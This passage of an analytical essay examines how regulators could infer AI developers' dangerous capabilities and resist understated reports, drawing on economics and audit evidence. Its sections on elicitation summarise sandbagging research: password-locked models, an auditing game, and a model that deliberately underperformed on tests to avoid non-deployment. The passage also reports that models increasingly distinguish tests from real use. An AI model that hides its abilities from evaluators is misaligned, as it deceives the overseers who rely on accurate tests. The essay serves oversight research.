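| Exempt on understated reports | 480 | 20 | 4,340 |
| Exempt on honest reports | 120 | 20 | 1,100 |
| Halt everyone, no exemptions | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Exempt on an audit with sensitivity 0.93 | 42 | 20 | 398 |
| Exempt on an audit with sensitivity 0.99 | 6 | 20 | 74 |

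With this weighting, halting everyone is far better than trusting understated reports, and better even than trusting honest ones. If a miss counted only twice as much as a wrongful halt, honest reports would do best, with a loss of 260, compared with 400 for halting everyone and 980 for understated reports. The objection to inference is therefore strong when developers test honestly or the capability is only moderately harmful, but weak when the regulator expects developers to understate and fears a catastrophe.

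### Estimating the link between developers

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator knows A's crossing raises B's probability to 0.6. In reality it would have to estimate that figure, most obviously from developers' own past reports.

Suppose that in 100 earlier cases, one developer's model reached some lower capability level and a second developer trained a model at the same scale. In 60 of them, the second model had the capability too. If the second developers tested honestly, they would have reported it in 50 cases, made up of 48 of the 60 models that had it and two false alarms among the other 40. If they understated, they would have reported it in only 14. A regulator that took these 14 reports at face value would estimate a 0.14 probability that B is above the threshold once A has crossed it. If it also trusted B's report of "below", it would lower that estimate to about 0.03,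 when the correct probability is 0.56.

The regulator can correct for this if it knows how much the developers understated:

true share = (reported share − 0.05) / (sensitivity − 0.05)

With a sensitivity of 0.2, the formula recovers 0.6 from 0.14. But if the regulator guesses a sensitivity of 0.3, it gets 0.36, and if it assumes honest testing with a sensitivity of 0.8, it gets 0.12. The correction therefore depends on the sensitivity, which a strategic developer conceals. Bank supervisors can infer a similar number by comparing different banks' estimates for the same loan, and an AI regulator could have several developers' testers evaluate the same model.

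### Who reports a crossing first

The regulator also learns something from A reporting first. If every developer tested equally hard and reported equally promptly, the first to report a crossing would usually have a somewhat more capable model than its rivals. But if developers are strategic, the first to report may just be the most candid.

Suppose A and B both cross eventually, and each is equally likely to cross first. A always reports its crossing at once. B reports its crossing at once with a probability equal to its test's sensitivity, and otherwise says nothing. When A reports first, B has already crossed in 17% of cases if it tests honestly, and in 44% if it understates its capabilities. If B understates, a regulator that assumed A was ahead would therefore be wrong nearly half the time, and would underestimate the probability that B had crossed.

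The first developer to report a crossing may also be the most skilled at elicitation. That makes its result more useful, because the regulator can try the same prompts, tools and harness on other developers' models. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the developer's thoroughness as evidence that its model is more dangerous than the others. Developers would then see that careful testing damages their reputations.

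A's report could also be an exaggeration, since Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer might trigger a pause to slow its competitors. If A's probability of being above the threshold was 0.2 before it tested, the same as B's, then B's probability must fall to 0.1 if A is below, to be consistent with the other figures. If A's report comes from an honest test with the same error rates as B's, there is an 80% chance that A is above, and B's probability rises to 0.50, instead of the 0.60 it would reach if A were known to be above. If A exaggerates, so that it reports "above" for one harmless model in five, B's probability rises only to 0.35. Outside confirmation of the first crossing is therefore valuable, and it is relatively easy to get because a tester can watch the model succeed.

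### Data from before a halt loomed

A natural remedy is to estimate the link from results that developers recorded before they expected a halt, when no rule gave them a reason to hide a crossing. Measurements they took for their own engineering look especially useful, because a developer that misled its own engineers would have damaged its product.

This helps only to a degree, because developers had other reasons to skew their results. For example, their own if-then commitments encouraged them to understate their capabilities, while marketing encouraged overstatement. The sample is also small, because few developers are at the frontier. If the regulator had only 20 earlier cases and the second developer also had the capability in 12 of them, the true share could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 0.8. The probability that B has the capability after an honest report of "below" would then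 be between roughly 0.12 and 0.46.

Data also go out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. It adds that a single innovation, the transformer architecture, reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A developer that finds such an improvement and keeps it secret can have a model far more capable than a rival's at the same scale, whatever one would expect from older data.

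Developers may also already have a reason to understate their models' capabilities. Leading developers and legislators have been discussing limits on frontier training since at least the autumn of 2026, so anything a developer records from now on could be strategic. Older data are more trustworthy but describe weaker models.

### Yardstick competition

Economists have studied a similar problem in regulated monopolies. If a regulator sets a water company's price equal to its costs, the company gains nothing by becoming more efficient, and the regulator can't tell how low its costs could go. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed making each firm's price depend on the costs of identical firms.

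Suppose three identical water companies each spend $100 per customer. Under ordinary regulation, a company that cuts its costs to $90 soon has to charge $90. If the regulator instead sets each company's price at the average cost of the other two, the efficient company still receives $100 and keeps the difference. All three have the same incentive, so costs and prices fall together. Shleifer found that, in equilibrium, each firm cuts its costs by the socially efficient amount. He noted that Medicare, the American public health insurer, paid hospitals in a very similar way.

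If the regulator halts B because of A's crossing and allows no exemptions, B's own report doesn't affect the outcome. This applies the idea behind Shleifer's scheme to capability, but it lacks two of the scheme's features.

The first difference is the reward for setting a good yardstick. An efficient water company profits from its low costs, even though they reduce its rivals' prices, whereas a developer that reveals a crossing stops its own training along with everyone else's. The scheme removes B's incentive to understate but not A's, even though it needs A's result as the yardstick.

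The second condition is that the firms must be alike, or differ only in ways the regulator can observe. Shleifer's mechanism can adjust for observable differences, such as a hospital's mix of patients. For AI models, a regulator could adjust for compute and perhaps for architecture. Training data and the details of later fine-tuning are harder to observe, and B has an incentive to argue that they matter a great deal.

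### Making developers bet on one another

A regulator can also use what B knows about its rivals. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, a paper on regulated industries, starts by observing that competitors probably know something about a regulated firm's private information, and that regulators should find a way to extract what they know. The most striking result on how to extract it comes from auction theory.

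A bidder normally keeps some profit because only the bidder knows what the item is worth to them. *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Crémer and McLean, 1985) gives conditions under which a seller can take all of that profit. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) shows exactly when an auction can earn the seller as much as if it knew every bidder's valuation. Because each bidder's valuation carries information about the others', the seller can offer lotteries, in effect bets on what the other bidders will report, that are fair for a truthful bidder and bad for a liar.

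The same method works for B, at least in theory. Suppose the regulator asks B for a declaration before anyone has tested A's model. B should expect A to cross the threshold with probability 0.6 if it knows its own model is above, and 0.1 if it knows its own model is below. If B declares "below", it must also accept a bet in which it receives $1.2 billion if A's model proves to be below the threshold and pays $10.8 billion if A crosses.

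- An honest B with a harmless model breaks even on average: 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 10.8 = 0.
- A dishonest B with a dangerous model loses heavily: 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 10.8 = −6.

If permission to continue is worth $6 billion, as it was to the close rival in the earlier payoff example, the bet cancels the gain from lying. The regulator needs only a reliable finding about A's model and doesn't have to test B's.

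This works even when the link is very weak. According to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), correlation "even only to an arbitrarily small degree" typically lets a designer extract virtually all of the profit from private information. That is reason for suspicion, and *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) calls the result a puzzle because it suggests that private information often has no value to its holders. The 2018 paper lists reasons why full extraction may fail, including limited liability, budget constraints, risk aversion and collusion.

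*Penalties have limits.* A penalty of $10.8 billion is about 22% of B's $50 billion turnover and roughly seven times the fine that European law would allow. The bet would have to be larger if A's crossing were more weakly linked to whether B's model is dangerous. If B expected A to cross with probability 0.25 when B's model was dangerous and 0.19 when it was harmless, the same deterrence would require a prize of $18 billion and a penalty of $78 billion, which is more than B's annual turnover. Although the bet is fair on average, one honest developer in ten would owe $10.8 billion because of a rival's model, and it's hard to imagine a court enforcing that.

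*The regulator must know the correlation.* If an honest B actually expects A to cross with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the bet costs it $1.2 billion on average, and it may refuse to take part. If a dangerous B expects a crossing with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, lying still earns it $3.6 billion. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* shows that full extraction fails once uncertainty about beliefs is large enough. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) examines whether a seller could learn the correlation from samples, and leaves open whether finitely many samples would be enough when there are infinitely many possible distributions. An AI regulator has few samples, and most are developers' reports.

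*Developers can change the correlation.* *The Full Surplus Extraction Theorem with Hidden Actions* (Obara 2003) considers agents whose private information depends partly on an earlier action that nobody else observes. It finds that full extraction is still possible under a condition on the information structure. For AI, the hidden action could be a decision to use unusual data or a different architecture. A developer might do that for good engineering reasons and welcome the side effect that A's results predict less about the developer's own model.

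The Crémer and McLean result is therefore of little practical use for a halt. A regulator could still use a mild version of it, such as asking each developer for sealed forecasts of its rivals' test results and first auditing the developers whose forecasts don't fit their claims about their own models.

### Collusion among developers

Yardsticks and bets both depend on developers not coordinating their reports. If A and B agree that neither will report a crossing, the regulator has no yardstick for B, and B wins its bet every time.

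*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) studies agents who have correlated private information and can collude against their regulator. Without collusion, agents keep their profit from private information if there is no correlation, but can lose all of it with even the slightest correlation. Collusion removes this abrupt change, so weak correlation helps the regulator only a little. The regulator has to accept some inefficiency, but gets close to the ideal outcome as the correlation becomes almost perfect.

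Tangerås disagreed about that last point. In a seminar paper, he found that collusion is costly to society even when the correlation is near perfect. The published version, *Collusion-proof yardstick competition* (Tangerås, 2002), shows that collusion is costly only if firms can commit to side payments. In his model, firms must make their deal before they learn their private information and can't communicate afterwards.

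That condition is probably less reassuring for a scale-wide halt than for a water industry. Before the first crossing, almost every developer at the covered scale loses from a halt, so each gains from the others' silence and no one has to be paid to stay silent. They wouldn't need an explicit agreement, because a shared industry test that happened to be easy to fail would have the same effect, and it could look like responsible standard-setting.

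After a crossing, exemptions should make collusion harder, because they give developers a motive to expose one another's false reports. An agreement that held before the crossing could soon break down, though two developers might still agree not to challenge each other's claims.

Experiments suggest that collusion depends on the number and similarity of firms. *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (2017) presents a theory in which adding firms of equal size may make collusion easier, and reports a stronger effect in the laboratory than the theory predicted. Differences in firm size hinder collusion. *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, another experimental study, starts from the hypothesis that firms collude more readily when they earn little by acting alone. A halt with no exemptions is an extreme case, since an honest developer that acts alone earns nothing.

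### Halts triggered by compute

A regulator could do without capability reports by banning training above a fixed amount of compute. Such proposals go back several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, called for a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have hardware report its computation directly to an international agency.

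The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed version. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Anthropic's proposed framework, and further training above 10^23 operations for existing models. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 must first hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computation, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by capability, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, so they use compute as "an available proxy".

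A ban that doesn't wait for a crossing relies on an even broader inference than one that does. In the running example, only 200 of 1,000 models at B's scale are above the threshold before A crosses, so a ban at that scale stops 800 harmless models, twice as many as a halt after the crossing. If missing a dangerous model counts nine times as much as stopping a harmless one, the ban is still better than doing nothing, with a weighted loss of 800 against 1,800. Scher and colleagues defend a low limit on similar grounds, arguing that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

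As under the Sanders bill, B now has a reason to understate its compute instead of its model's capabilities. It could pass off training as *inference*, which is running a finished model for customers, or spread a training run across small sites that no inspector visits. The draft treaty requires owners to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips in a declared facility. Owners must also declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors may rerun some of the work to check. According to an estimate in the treaty, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

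Compute leaves more physical evidence than capability does. One H100 uses about as much power as an average home, as Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, so a cluster of 50,000 draws as much as a town. Three Berkeley professors argued in Mint in 2026 that training well beyond the current frontier would tie up hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the evader would have to convince the world that all of them were doing something else. Still, Scher says research on checking how chips are used is at an early stage, and he is unsure that inspectors could find smaller data centres.

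The proxy also gets worse with time. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, then in just over two years a run of 10^24 operations will achieve what takes 10^25 today. A compute limit may speed this up, since a developer that can't buy more computation has more reason to use what it has efficiently. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better training methods and let the treaty's technical body lower the limits.

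The treaty body needs to know what models can do to decide when to lower the compute thresholds. The draft treaty provides for tests of models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the body can pause a single run or a whole "class of training runs". A developer in that range would again have a reason to make its model look weak and to argue that its training run belongs to a different class. But the body can demand copies of the model during and after training, so it could run the tests itself.

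## Experiments on test effort and on finding hidden capability

The calculations so far used invented sensitivities, such as 0.3 for a careless test and 0.9 for a careful one. Two kinds of experiment help show whether gaps of that size are realistic. In one, researchers keep a model fixed and vary how hard they test it. In the other, they hide an ability in a model and ask testers to find it. These experiments show how far a developer could lower a score and what access an auditor would need to notice. They can't show whether real developers understate their models' capabilities, because the researchers choose how hard to test and what to hide.

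### What a bigger computing budget does to a score

Much of the evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In its cyber tests, a model attacks a practice target until it succeeds or uses up its budget of *tokens*, the fragments of text it reads and writes. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after their budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators usually allow.

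AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. A regulator with a danger threshold of 8 hours would have found the model far below it on the smaller budget and well above it on the larger one. The 14-hour figure is rough, since the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described the suite in May 2026.

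A cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI studied its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Capability thresholds tend to concern long and difficult tasks, so a small budget most reduces the scores that could trigger a halt.

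Gains in other subjects are less even. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks. The table gives the average gain beyond the largest budget that evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment | Average gain, in points |
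|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so the gain was between one and two problems per model. Scores on the two software benchmarks barely changed, partly because evaluators already allow generous budgets for them. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on software tasks rose by about 25%. HealthBench scores stayed about the same even with 600 times the usual budget.

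AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that even security tasks differ in this way. Bigger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully improve scores on a test of defensive work, where models often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the key clue. A developer could therefore greatly lower a hacking score by keeping the budget small. None of these experiments covered biological weapons, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

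### Retries, training and how much effort is enough

McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries raised the share of questions solved by 9 percentage points without feedback, and by 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right. An honest developer could object that this method counts a question as solved if any submission is correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, the solve rate fell on most benchmarks. The objection is weaker for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

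Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower set of examples, can matter more than retries. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on hacking tasks. This raised the model's success rate on the NYU CTF Bench benchmark from 2.0% to 7.7% with one attempt at each task, and from 3.0% to 9.6% with two. Some of the gain may be new skill rather than an ability the model already had.

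Davidson and colleagues made the general point in the title of a 2023 paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes that testers match what a motivated bad actor would do, but concedes that they can always find some further improvement and that the right amount of effort is an open question. Until someone sets a standard for that effort, a regulator would struggle to punish developers for under-elicitation.

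Weak elicitation isn't proof of bad intent either. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a similar gap in AI papers by academics, who have no halt to avoid, and suggests that publication delays, limited access to models and reporting habits may contribute to it.

Cost is a poor excuse for limited testing, at least for cyber tests. AISI paid about $10 for an average run at its limit of 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive. Running 71 hacking tasks five times each, as in the data that McFadyen and colleagues used, would cost around $3,600. In the payoff example earlier, careless testing was worth $720 million to a developer that wanted an exemption. Common practice is a better excuse, because a developer could use the same budget as most other evaluators, report the result truthfully and still get a score well below what its model can do.

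A regulator could ask for a curve of scores against test budget instead of a single score. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether a model still reaches harder tasks as the budget grows. An auditor could apply the same check to a developer's records. If the score was still climbing when the developer stopped the test, the result is only a lower bound on the model's capability. Even 50 million tokens gave only a lower bound for the ten models in the hacking data, since all of them were still improving at that budget.

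### Whether testers can find a hidden ability

A bigger budget helps when a developer has tested too little, but it may not help when somebody has altered the model to do badly. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could be made to underperform on dangerous questions while keeping their general performance. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), their work showed that "the model or its handlers", which would include the developer, could shape the scores arbitrarily.

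In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) then asked whether a tester could recover the hidden performance. They built models that showed their full ability only when a prompt contained a password. The testers didn't have the password, but they could train the models. On tasks with long written answers, such as coding and mathematics, training on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Poor examples recovered less, however many the testers used.

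When testers had no good examples but could recognise a correct answer, they could often train the model by rewarding its successes. This failed when the model almost never succeeded at the start, as happened in mathematics.

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), also studied password-locked models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), cites it as further evidence that training on a few examples can recover hidden ability. Both earlier projects concentrated on that recovery and did not put testers in an auditor's position, where some models are honest and a wrong accusation counts as a failure.

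Taylor and colleagues, of AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up that situation as a game. One team prepared five models, two of which hid part of their ability, and another team had to identify those two. In the first phase, the testers had 160 hours of work and access to the models' weights, the numbers that define a model. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity, but they couldn't train them. The testers caught one of the two hiding models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. They wrote that they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other hiding model.

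In the second phase, the testers got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single example exposed Cedar, and the testers correctly cleared one harmless model. But they dropped their correct suspicion of the other model that was hiding capability and still suspected two harmless ones, so they judged only two of the five models correctly. Later analysis showed that training the missed model on the one task where it underperformed would have raised its score by about 35 points, but the testers had run out of time to try this.

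The false alarms are partly excusable because the first team had deliberately given two of the harmless models odd habits. In an easier trial round, the testers caught one of two models that were hiding capability and accused no harmless ones. The third harmless model in the main round was simply weak, but the testers had expected it to outperform their reference model and found its failures suspicious. This mistake is more relevant to a halt, because a regulator could easily repeat it if it expects a non-crossing developer's model to be as capable as the one that crossed.

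An outside auditor may have much less access than these testers did. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested an audit that uses only a model's answers and compares their pattern with those of 171 ordinary models. When set to flag one ordinary model in ten, the audit caught 57 of 61 runs with two kinds of deliberate underperformance, but only 11 of 31 with another kind. A developer would presumably choose whichever kind the audit misses. In the earlier payoff example, a regulator had to catch 80% of understatements to deter them, so a detection rate of 35% would be far too low.

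Simpler checks did worse. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that checking for scores worse than guessing failed to flag small models that researchers had told to underperform, although another statistic would have caught one of them immediately. Asking models whether they are sandbagging isn't reliable either. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked five ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Three answered them all correctly, but the other two wrongly admitted to some form of sandbagging, one on three questions and the other on six.

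| Experiment | Testers' access | Hidden ability found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | Answers only | 57 of 61 runs, or 11 of 31, depending on the kind | 10%, set in advance |
| Taylor and colleagues, trial round | Answers and prompts | 1 of 2 models | 0 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Weights, but no training | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Weights and training | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 |
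| Greenblatt and colleagues | Training | Most of the hidden performance on most tasks | Not measured |

The rows for Taylor and colleagues cover too few cases to estimate the sensitivity that the earlier formulas need. One detection in two cases is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

### Recovering an ability without proving who hid it

Detection went badly in the auditing game, but a regulator running a halt has a somewhat easier job. It needs to know whether a model is above the threshold, not why its first score was low. Training on one correct example of a task brought both models that were hiding capability up to full performance on that task. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any underperformance, since detecting it reliably is harder.

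A jump in the score after training could end a false exemption, but it wouldn't prove that the developer knew the model was more capable, which a fine requires. One harmless model in the game gained 10 points on a science test from the same training.

Training can also raise a model's score by more than the model was hiding. The model that the testers failed to catch was hiding about 13 points, but training added about 35. A developer could argue that the auditors had taught its model the dangerous skill. That defence is reasonable if the feared attacker is a customer who can only send prompts, but weak if the attacker might steal the model, because a thief could train it too.

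The method depends on having correct examples of the task. Training on other tasks did not help the model that underperformed on only one task. For a biological threshold, someone would have to write correct solutions to the dangerous task or a close substitute. For open-ended work such as AI research, Taylor and colleagues doubt that anyone could produce correct examples. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that training may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who demonstrate the task.

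Real audits would differ from these experiments in ways that help both regulators and developers. Taylor's rules barred testers from comparing the suspect models with one another or identifying the public models they came from. A regulator could compare a developer's model with its predecessors and ask for the training records. But a determined developer could prepare its model to resist training. Greenblatt and colleagues say their work doesn't cover developers who deliberately hide capabilities from auditors, and Taylor's rules stopped the first team from optimising its models against tools that examine internal activity.

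### When the model holds back by itself

In most of these experiments, people deliberately made the model underperform, but a model may also hold back without its developer intending it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on AI scheming, recounts a study in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that they would not deploy it if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse than it had without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. *Propensities Please* (2026) used harmless data-analysis questions and told a model that it would lose some of its abilities if it scored highly. The paper concludes that a model might sandbag when it believes oversight is effective.

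Both experiments gave the model a reason to fail, so they don't show how often models fail on purpose in ordinary testing. The problem may be growing, though. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. Models can also underperform by accident. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer might try to delete dangerous knowledge from its model but only suppress it.

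Each of these possibilities gives a developer an innocent explanation if an auditor finds that a model can do far more than the developer reported. The developer can say that the model deceived the company's testers too, or that the company sincerely believed it had removed the ability. The regulator may suspect otherwise, but the test scores are consistent with both explanations.

Blaming the model helps the developer even if the excuse works only some of the time. If it let the developer escape the fine half the time, the detection rate needed for deterrence in the earlier example would rise from 80% to 89%.

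A halt also weakens a developer's usual motive to investigate a model that really is deliberately underperforming on tests, because the low score can lead to an exemption from the halt. The developer could notice something odd in the model's reasoning and decide not to look further. That would be under-elicitation, and the developer would already have an excuse for it.

Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not reliably sandbag undetected without specific training, although they give no strong assurance of this. A model that chose to fail might reveal the decision in its written reasoning, as the model in the mathematics experiment did. If training uncovers a large hidden ability and the reasoning shows no decision to hide it, the regulator should be more inclined to suspect that the developer hid the ability or that an attempt to remove it failed. The training records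 could help the regulator tell which happened.

A simpler option is for the regulator to disregard the cause of a low score when deciding whether to grant an exemption. It could require every applicant to train its model on correct examples before the test, and judge the model by its score afterwards. A developer could still blame the model for an earlier low score, but could no longer use that excuse to continue training.

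## Field evidence from polluters, banks and carmakers

Factories, banks and carmakers profit from reporting a low number when they measure themselves against a costly limit, whereas nobody in the testing experiments gained from a low score. In several of these industries, outsiders have later measured the same thing. Their results show how much firms understate their own figures and which checks reduce the understatement.

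### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have had to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sampled air and wastewater in three seasons and reported to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, an auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports, and a plant that filed nothing risked closure.

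Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists who studied the system that its reports were unreliable. Audit prices supported this. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

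- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant. They typically did so about ten days after the original visit.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched these back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

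Near the end, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old rules. The table compares the auditors' readings with the colleges'. The last row is calculated from the others, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
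| Gap between the two, meaning false reports of compliance | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

The auditors' sensitivity, shown in the last row, is close to the 0.3 and 0.9 assumed earlier for careless and careful tests. The new rules would have raised it from far below the 80% needed for deterrence in the payoff example to slightly above it.

Many of the false readings were just under the limit. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors under the old rules reported that 73% of plants emitted between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. A regulator could look for a similar cluster of capability scores just below a danger threshold, although with only a handful of developers it would have few scores to examine. If it exempted only models well below the threshold, the cluster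 might just move down.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. The firm's skills were the same in both settings, so the difference came from how it was hired, paid and checked. An expert AI evaluator's strictness could likewise depend on its contract.

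The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the last one had an effect, because reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors can take higher pay without reporting more accurately, and back-checks do little if plants still choose their auditors and prefer lenient ones.

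More accurate reports also led the treated plants to cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, but almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. When its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened a plant with closure or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% when pollution was more than ten times the limit. If an AI regulator were similarly reluctant to stop a developer whose model was only just over the threshold, better audits would do little to deter that developer from understating its model's capabilities.

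Plants could also file no audit, often without penalty, and about 30% did so in a typical year. Some had good reasons, such as a change of product, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that the non-filers under the old rules included especially dirty plants. A sceptical regulator of the kind in Milgrom's theory would have assumed the worst about every plant that failed to file.

### More inspections

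*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second trial that the same economists ran alongside the first. The regulator's own staff inspected a randomly chosen group of plants twice as often as usual, and compliance rose only slightly.

The likely reason is that most random visits did not go to the dirtiest plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might make ten visits a year to those it expected to be the dirtiest. Using a model fitted to the trial, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They add that the regulator still knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

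An AI regulator could audit every frontier developer, but it would still have to choose which models to examine and which abilities to test thoroughly. One developer's crossing helps the regulator make those choices for the others, because it shows which capability to look for and which prompts and tools brought it out. If the regulator uses the crossing only to direct audits, a wrong guess about another developer wastes some of the auditors' time instead of halting a harmless model.

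### Banks' trading risk

Banks must hold capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses, in proportion to the risks they take. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, large banks estimate some of these risks themselves. For trading, a bank reports its *value-at-risk*, a loss that it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. A lower figure immediately reduces the capital the bank must hold. Supervisors later count the *exceptions*, days on which the bank lost more than its reported value-at-risk, and require more capital if there are too many.

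*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. It counts exceptions, which are days when a bank's trading losses exceed its reported value-at-risk. A bank that reports accurately should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter however risky its trading is, because a riskier portfolio should have a higher reported value-at-risk. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an overall average of 0.54 a quarter.

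A financial crisis might explain this without any dishonesty, if the banks that lost capital also had models that failed in unusual markets. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a jump in the penalty for exceptions. According to their presentation of the paper, a bank's required capital is its value-at-risk times a multiplier. The multiplier is 3.00 for up to four exceptions in the past year, jumps to 3.40 at five, then climbs slowly to 4.00 at ten. Once a bank has reached five, each further exception therefore raises the multiplier by less. Banks just past the jump had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it, and their models are unlikely to have suddenly become worse at that point.

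The penalty is also weak. The table shows what would happen to a bank over 252 trading days if its results were normally distributed, which is only approximately true in real markets.

| Understatement of value-at-risk | Expected exceptions in a year | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 11% |
| 10% | 4.6 | 48% |
| 25% | 10.2 | 97% |

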